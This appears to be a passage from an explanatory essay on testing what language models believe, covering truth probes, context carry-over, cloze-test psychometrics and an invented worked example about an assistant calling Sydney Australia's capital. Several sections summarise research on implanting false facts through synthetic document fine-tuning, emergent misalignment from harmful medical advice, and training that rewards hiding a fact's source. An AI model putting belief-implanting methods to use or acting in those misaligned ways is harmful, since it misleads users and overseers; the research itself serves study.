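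Probes also learn from many labelled examples, which gives them an unfair advantage. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on the last two sets, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on the first.

### How earlier sentences change a probe's verdict

Carry-over can also affect an activation probe. The probe doesn't depend on the word the model writes, but the internal states it reads reflect the whole prompt. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how much a probe's output for a statement changes when other sentences come first.

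In one example, the statement to be judged was an answer to the question of whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The sentences before it gave relevant facts, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere. In other versions, these sentences were unrelated to the question or consisted of random characters. Schouten and colleagues divided the effect of the useless text by the effect of the relevant text:

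$$\text{error} = \frac{|p(h \mid \text{useless text}) - p(h)|}{|p(h \mid \text{relevant text}) - p(h)|}$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probe's probability that statement $h$ is true when nothing comes before it. An ideal probe would score zero. One of the most accurate probes for Llama 2 7B scored 1.04 with random characters and 0.90 with unrelated sentences, so irrelevant text changed its output about as much as relevant text did. A similar probe trained on statements with relevant text before them scored 0.52 and 0.58, which is better but still far from zero.

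In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the instruction-tuned model's probe readings depended more than the base model's on whether an earlier sentence affirmed or denied a fact. Schouten and colleagues take this to mean that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment. They did not test a model's own replies, but if these have the same effect, an assistant's claim about Sydney could change the probe's reading as well as the next completion, so a probe also needs a fresh context.

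The text can also make it unclear whose belief the probe has found. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes probes that read what a character in a story believes separately from what is true in the story. They were over 80% accurate when applied to some components of the model.

### Implanting a false fact

Since nobody knows in advance what a model believes, it is hard to check any of these instruments. One solution is to implant a false fact and see which tests detect it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to convince Llama 3.3 70B of 24 falsehoods, one at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used persuasive prompts, direct edits to the weights, and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of machine-written documents that take the false fact for granted. They then measured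 the depth of the belief in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the fact when another model argues against it, or when the prompt warns that its training included something false?
- **Internal representation.** Do probes classify the fact as true?

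Editing the weights worked poorly. Prompting and training on documents both led the model to use the false facts in related tasks, but prompted models often gave them up under pressure. Models trained on documents usually kept all but the most implausible facts.

The probe results show why one test isn't enough. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted facts as true after either prompting or document training, although the prompted models would soon abandon them. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed the most plausible ones from document training. The model may still believe a falsehood that a probe identifies, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise and the probe may have detected traces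 of them.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any fact placed in a special tag. They counted a success only when the model used the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, the success rate rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 other facts. A one-word completion in a cloze test does not show whether the model treats the prompt as its source.

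Readings of the trained model's internals also suggested that it no longer represented the tagged facts as false, though it gave them up under pressure more easily than models trained directly on them. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not citing the tag, which raised its scores further. They warn that this made the scores harder to trust, because the training targeted the behaviour the scores measured.

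They also used a cloze item to check for side effects, comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" after a question such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is". Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, even on unrelated subjects, while the model trained with the tag kept most of this ability.

### Role-play and emergent misalignment

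Playing a character is more like the flat-earth pamphlet, because the model has a reason to state falsehoods without believing them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They examined claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether".

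They compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The probe scores are on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. To test commitment, the researchers put the claim in the model's mouth and then objected that many experts disagree. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

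| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer process that trains the model on a description of the character's voice and worldview. Prompting the model to play a character also changed its internal states little, although the model always adopted the character's identity. So a model can speak fluently as Darwin while its internal states still represent Darwin's mistakes as false.

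The last row is not directly comparable with the others because the misaligned model was tested on different statements. The row gives the figure for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised people who committed them, where the model's probe score rose most. Its scores for neutral claims hardly changed. The probe score is also a poor predictor of whether a model will stand by any one claim. Models trained on in-character answers stood by about 7% of claims with low probe scores and 27% of those with high ones. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

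Prompting had little effect on the probes here, but in Slocum and colleagues' experiment it made them classify falsehoods as true. This may be because Slocum and colleagues chose prompts to convince the model that a claim was true, while a role-play prompt only tells it whom to imitate. If so, a probe, unlike a completion, could sometimes distinguish a model that has accepted a false statement from one that is only continuing someone else's text.

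### Whether there is one belief to find

There may sometimes be no single answer to what a model really believes. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find errors in a text that stated the same law, it correctly called the law false. The experiment gives no reason to treat either response as the real belief and the other as a lapse.

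On a deflationary view, a model's belief is just how it tends to answer and act in different contexts. If a model writes "Canberra" in reference texts, sends visitors to Canberra to see parliament, and says "Sydney" in casual chat, then that is a complete description of its belief. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly use "belief" as shorthand for a pattern of probe scores and behaviour, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can attribute beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that many theories of belief require no internal representation of truth. They look for one because it would be useful, and say that if models have none, attributing beliefs to them would be much less helpful.

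The view fits the experiments well, since wording, role and earlier sentences all change what a model writes. But even if the view is right, some patterns of answers are more consistent than others. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, a single number per case predicted most of the judgments and decisions of the most capable models, and it is useful to summarise such a pattern as one belief. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering results also suggest that at least some answers depend on a shared internal state.

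Researchers could test how far this sharing goes for a particular fact by altering a model's representation of Australia's capital and then checking its completions, chat answers and travel advice. If all three changed together, it would make sense to speak of one belief behind them. If only the completions changed, the researchers would have learned how the model continues texts about Australia, but would need separate evidence about what it will tell a user.

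## How to build a cloze probe that keeps the sources apart

Language testers first tried to find out what a cloze test measures by comparing people's scores on it with their scores on other tests. This didn't work, for reasons that matter to anyone designing a cloze test for a language model.

### Why high correlations were not enough

In 1971 Oller and Conrad compared learners' cloze scores with their scores on other English tests. McKamey reports that cloze correlated 0.80 with reading, 0.82 with dictation, 0.58 with grammar and 0.59 with vocabulary. The correlation with reading is weak evidence that a cloze test measures reading in particular, because the correlation with dictation was slightly higher. Oller and Conrad concluded that cloze measures general proficiency in the language. McKamey thinks it more likely that researchers don't fully understand a test that correlates with almost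 every other language test.

A common cause can produce correlations this high, because people who are good at English tend to do well on every English test. If cloze scores correlate at 0.90 with overall proficiency and reading scores correlate at 0.89 with it, the two sets of scores will correlate at about 0.80 (0.90 × 0.89) even if they have nothing else in common.

Model size can have the same effect, since larger language models tend to do better on most tests. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding that simple statistical analyses of benchmark scores tend to pick up a model's size instead of its specific abilities. Higher cloze scores for larger models are therefore weak evidence that the test measures stored knowledge.

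### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test needs two kinds of support. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same quality. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different qualities. A score always reflects both the quality and the method, so a tester has to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

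1. Two methods of measuring the same quality should correlate substantially.
2. They should correlate more highly than tests that share neither quality nor method.
3. They should also correlate more highly than tests of different qualities that share a method.
4. The qualities should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods the tester uses.

One of their examples is a 1936 study of a social intelligence test, which they compare with a test of mental alertness. Each test had memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts. The three parts of the social intelligence test had an average correlation of only 0.28 with one another, but 0.33 with parts of the mental alertness test that used a different method. The scores were therefore no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

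*Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that a test's results should correlate with the results of tests of similar things, and only with those. Oller and Conrad's cloze results meet the first requirement because they correlate with reading scores, but they also correlate with dictation scores, so there is little evidence that the test measures reading specifically. Tests of language models often have similar problems. According to *Coordinates of Capability*, *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks and found widespread failures of construct validity.

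Bachman looked for discriminant evidence within a single cloze test in *The Trait Structure of Cloze Test Scores* (1982). He used rational deletion to make three kinds of blank. Syntactic blanks needed only the clause, cohesive blanks needed links between clauses or sentences, and strategic blanks needed the larger pattern of the text. He then compared three explanations of the scores: one general ability, three separate abilities, or a general ability plus three specific ones. The last can be written as

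$$x_i = \lambda_i G + \mu_i S_{k(i)} + e_i$$

where $x_i$ is a person's score on a group of blanks, $G$ is general ability, $S_{k(i)}$ is the specific ability for that kind of blank, and $e_i$ is error. The weights $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ show how much each ability matters. This explanation fitted best, but in most cases the general ability had the larger weight.

Later evidence for separate abilities is weaker. Yoshizawa, Takase and Otsuki (2023), in *The Trait Structure of the Edinburgh Project on Extensive Reading Placement/Progress Test*, sorted 141 blanks into Bachman's three kinds and analysed the answers of 442 Japanese students. A model combining general and specific abilities again fitted best, but only 8 of the 27 weights on specific abilities were statistically significant, while all the general weights were. The specific abilities for syntactic and cohesive blanks also correlated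 perfectly, so the analysis did not separate them. *Multiple-Choice Cloze Items and the Test of English as a Foreign Language* reports that scores on four categories of blank correlated about as highly as their reliability allowed, so the categories ranked people in nearly the same way.

The claim that a blank tests knowledge is therefore only a hypothesis. With a model, a tester can check it by changing one source of the answer at a time and leaving everything else the same.

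### Choosing and scoring the items

Rational deletion suits this purpose because the tester can choose facts for which the sources lead to different answers. Australia, Canada, Turkey and Nigeria are useful because their capitals are not their largest cities. A test with only such countries would reward a model that always avoids the largest city, so it should also include countries whose capital is the largest city, such as France and Japan.

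The answer format has to stay the same throughout. In *Cloze method*, Chapelle and Abraham (1990) gave learners different tests made from the same text. Two of the tests had the same blanks, but learners wrote the missing words in one and chose them from four options in the other. The written version correlated 0.695 with a vocabulary test, while the multiple-choice version correlated only 0.180. The multiple-choice version also had the study's highest correlation with reading, 0.862. The exact figures deserve little weight, because only about 50 people took each version and correcting the correlations for test unreliability made them less certain. Still, a tester who compares a written completion with a multiple-choice answer can't tell whether a difference comes from the earlier claim or from the format.

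The tester should write several paraphrases of each item, such as "The capital of Australia is" and "Australia's capital city is", and use the same ones in every condition. A wording that happens to favour Sydney will then favour it in each condition being compared.

Marking should accept any answer that names the right thing. For one set of cloze tests, Brown had three native speakers list acceptable answers in advance. They added a new answer only if two of them agreed, and rechecked the tests they had already marked. *A Meta-Analysis of Second Language Cloze Testing Research* (Watanabe and Koyama, 2008) found that this kind of scoring was more reliable than exact-word scoring, by about 0.07 on average where researchers had scored the same test both ways. When a model gives an unexpected answer, such as "the ACT" for the Australian Capital Territory, whoever judges it should not know which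 condition it came from.

### What reliability does and does not show

Reliability is how consistently a test distinguishes between the people who take it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Published figures for cloze tests range from 0.13 to 0.96. Some of this variation depends on who takes the test. When Brown gave one cloze test to eight groups of learners, its reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.95.

The groups differed in how widely their scores were spread. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not error, so the typical error is

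$$\text{error} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. For the most varied group this gives $12.45 \times \sqrt{0.05} \approx 2.8$ blanks, and for the least varied $3.38 \times \sqrt{0.69} \approx 2.8$. The test was equally precise in both groups, but 2.8 blanks matter more when everyone has a similar score.

With a single model there is no group of people, but facts can take their place and paraphrases can take the place of blanks. Reliability then measures how consistently the paraphrases separate the facts the model completes correctly from the ones it doesn't. For answers marked right or wrong, Watanabe and Koyama prefer a formula called K-R20:

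$$\text{K-R20} = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(1-p_i)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of paraphrases, $p_i$ is the share of facts the model gets right with paraphrase $i$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the facts' total scores. A simpler formula, K-R21, assumes all items are equally hard. In one of Brown's comparisons, K-R21 gave 0.48 and K-R20 gave 0.64.

If the model completes every fact correctly, the scores have no spread and the formula can't be used, so the tester has to include harder facts to get a meaningful figure. A high reliability figure doesn't show that the items measure knowledge, because a test that only measured how famous each city is could be just as reliable.

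### The example in numbers

Suppose an assistant has told a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Later in the conversation, the user mentions a plan to see parliament and the Opera House on the same day. A tester measures the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" in five conditions. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Subject removed: "The capital of this country is" | 0.02 | 0.01 |
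| Fresh context: "The capital of Australia is" | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Relation changed: "The largest city in Australia is" | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Same conversation, after the claim | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Same conversation, claim masked but the later hint left in | 0.50 | 0.45 |

For each of the other conditions, the tester then takes the natural logarithm of the word's probability and subtracts the corresponding value from the fresh context. A difference of 0.69 means the word became twice as likely, and 2.30 means ten times as likely.

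| Change | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Naming Australia | +3.69 | +2.71 |
| Asking for the capital instead of the largest city | +4.38 | −1.79 |
| Adding the conversation with the claim | −1.16 | +1.54 |
| Adding the conversation with the claim masked | −0.47 | +1.10 |

The first row uses the subject-removed baseline. Naming Australia makes Canberra 40 times as likely, so the template alone can't explain the answer. But it also makes Sydney 15 times as likely, so this comparison doesn't rule out mere association.

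Changing the relation in the prompt separates association from stored facts. Youssef and colleagues describe comparing right and wrong relations, and this control extends that comparison by also tracking the rival answer, Sydney. Association alone would make each city about equally likely after both prompts. Instead, Canberra is 80 times as likely after "capital" as after "largest city", and Sydney is six times as likely after "largest city" as after "capital".

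Some of this difference could still come from the templates, because "The largest city in" may favour big cities whatever the country. To check, the tester needs a subject-removed baseline for this template too. Suppose "The largest city in this country is" gives Canberra 0.002 and Sydney 0.02. One can measure the model's preference for Canberra as

$$D = \log P(\text{Canberra}) - \log P(\text{Sydney})$$

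Changing "largest city" to "capital" raises $D$ by 6.17 with Australia named and by 3.00 with the country removed. The remaining 3.18 (allowing for rounding) depends on the country and the relation together, as one would expect if the model had stored facts about Australia's cities.

A model could also produce this result by following a rule of thumb, such as choosing a country's less famous city whenever the prompt says "capital". That rule would fail for France, where Paris is both the capital and the largest city. For France, the tester could change the relation with the prompt "The second-largest city in France is".

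The last two rows concern the conversation. The carry-over for Sydney is 1.54, which means that adding the conversation made the word almost five times as likely, so the completion inside the conversation is a poor guide to what the model would answer without it. This doesn't show that the claim caused the increase, since the conversation also contains other text.

With the claim masked, 1.10 of the 1.54 remains, so masking was not enough to recover the fresh-context answer, even though Canberra is again slightly more likely than Sydney. The hint about the Opera House is the likely cause, but the tester should delete it too to check. If Sydney then falls back to 0.15, the hint was a leak. If it doesn't, something else in the conversation also matters, and the minimum-context method can help find it.

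The fresh context also suggests an explanation for the original mistake. A model that chooses its answers at random with these probabilities will say "Sydney" in about one fresh conversation in seven. The assistant may have given this less likely answer once, and its presence in the conversation then made it the more likely one.

### Why the differences may not add up

It is tempting to conclude that 1.10 of the carry-over came from the hint and the other 0.44 from the claim. This would be right only if each had the same effect with and without the other. To find out, the tester needs a condition with the claim but not the hint. Suppose the probability of Sydney there is 0.68:

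| | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claim masked | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Claim present | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The claim raises the logarithm by 1.51 without the hint, but by only 0.44 with it. The hint raises it by 1.10 without the claim, but by only 0.03 with it. Either piece of text alone is enough to make the model favour Sydney, so there is no single correct way to divide the combined increase between them.

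The interaction measures how far the two effects are from adding up:

$$I = \log P_{\text{both}} - \log P_{\text{claim}} - \log P_{\text{hint}} + \log P_{\text{neither}}$$

The interaction here is −1.07, because the separate effects add up to 2.61 but the combined effect is only 1.54. The combined effect could not have equaled the sum, because raising the log probability of Sydney by 2.61 from a starting probability of 0.15 would give a probability of about 2, above the maximum of 1. $D$ has no upper limit, so using it instead avoids this ceiling, but the two pieces of text can still interact.

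The share of the carry-over that remains after masking also depends on the scale. On the logarithmic scale, it is 71% (1.10 of 1.54). In percentage points, the probability of Sydney rises by 55 with the claim and by 30 without it, so the share is 55%. A tester should therefore report the original probabilities as well as the differences.

### Checking the items on many facts

One fact can show how the conditions differ, but convergent and discriminant evidence require many facts. A tester could take 100 countries and measure the model's knowledge of each capital both by completion and by a practical choice, such as where to fly to visit parliament. The tester could then do the same for each country's largest city, using a different choice, such as where to open a shop that needs as many customers as possible.

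If the completions about capitals measure knowledge of capitals, they should agree with the choices about parliament. By Campbell and Fiske's third requirement, they should agree more closely with those choices than with completions about largest cities. The scores for capitals should also correlate only weakly with how often each capital appears in ordinary text. If that frequency predicts the scores as well as the choices do, the completions may mostly measure how famous each capital is. Current models may know nearly every capital, in which case the tester would need more obscure facts to get enough variation.

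Several paraphrases of one sentence don't provide this evidence, because they are almost the same method. Campbell and Fiske count agreement between very similar methods as reliability and agreement between very different ones as validity. The difference matters for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a personality questionnaire with ratings of their behavior and found a gap that a comparison with a second questionnaire might have missed.

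### When the provider gives no probabilities

If a model's provider doesn't release its probabilities, a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. Each attempt needs its own copy of the prompt so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

The sampling settings matter too. Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their choices are. For one-token answers, temperature $T$ changes the probabilities to

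$$P_T(a) = \frac{P(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b P(b)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, Canberra would come up about 28 times as often as Sydney in the fresh context, instead of about five times. Near 0, the model would almost always answer "Canberra", and the tester would learn only which answer is most likely. Some software also removes unlikely words before sampling, which makes them look impossible. If the model reasons before it answers, the count shows how often it reaches each answer after reasoning, not the probability it would give the word straight after the prompt.

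Counting also introduces sampling error. If a model's true probability of answering "Sydney" is $p$, the share observed in $n$ attempts has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 attempts and a true probability of 0.15, this is about 0.036, so the observed share will usually be between 8% and 22%. For the difference between the logarithms of two shares, the standard error is approximately

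$$\text{SE}_{\log} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p_1}{n_1 p_1} + \frac{1-p_2}{n_2 p_2}}$$

If the tester makes 100 attempts in each condition and happens to observe exactly the shares in the example, the results are as follows:

| Comparison for Sydney | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the claim, against fresh context | 1.54 | 1.06 to 2.02 |
| Conversation with the claim masked, against fresh context | 1.10 | 0.58 to 1.61 |
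| Conversation with the claim, against claim masked | 0.44 | 0.19 to 0.69 |

A hundred attempts are therefore enough to detect the carry-over and show that masking reduced it, but too few to measure precisely how much remained.

Rare answers are much harder to measure. With the subject removed, Sydney has a probability of 0.01 and a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 attempts. If it never appears, the observed share is zero, and the tester can't take its logarithm. The tester can only conclude that the true probability is probably below about 3%, since zero appearances in $n$ attempts give an upper limit of roughly $3/n$. Estimating a probability of 0.01 with a standard error of a fifth of its size would take about 2,500 attempts. Offering the model a choice between Canberra and Sydney would take fewer, but it would put both names in the prompt and change the answer format.

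Repeating the same wording reduces only the error from random sampling. It doesn't measure how the model responds to other wordings, so the tester should calculate the carry-over separately for each paraphrase and check how much the results vary. If nine paraphrases give carry-overs with a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of their average is $0.6/\sqrt{9} = 0.2$. If that spread reflects real differences between the paraphrases, the tester will learn more from writing new ones than from repeating the old ones.
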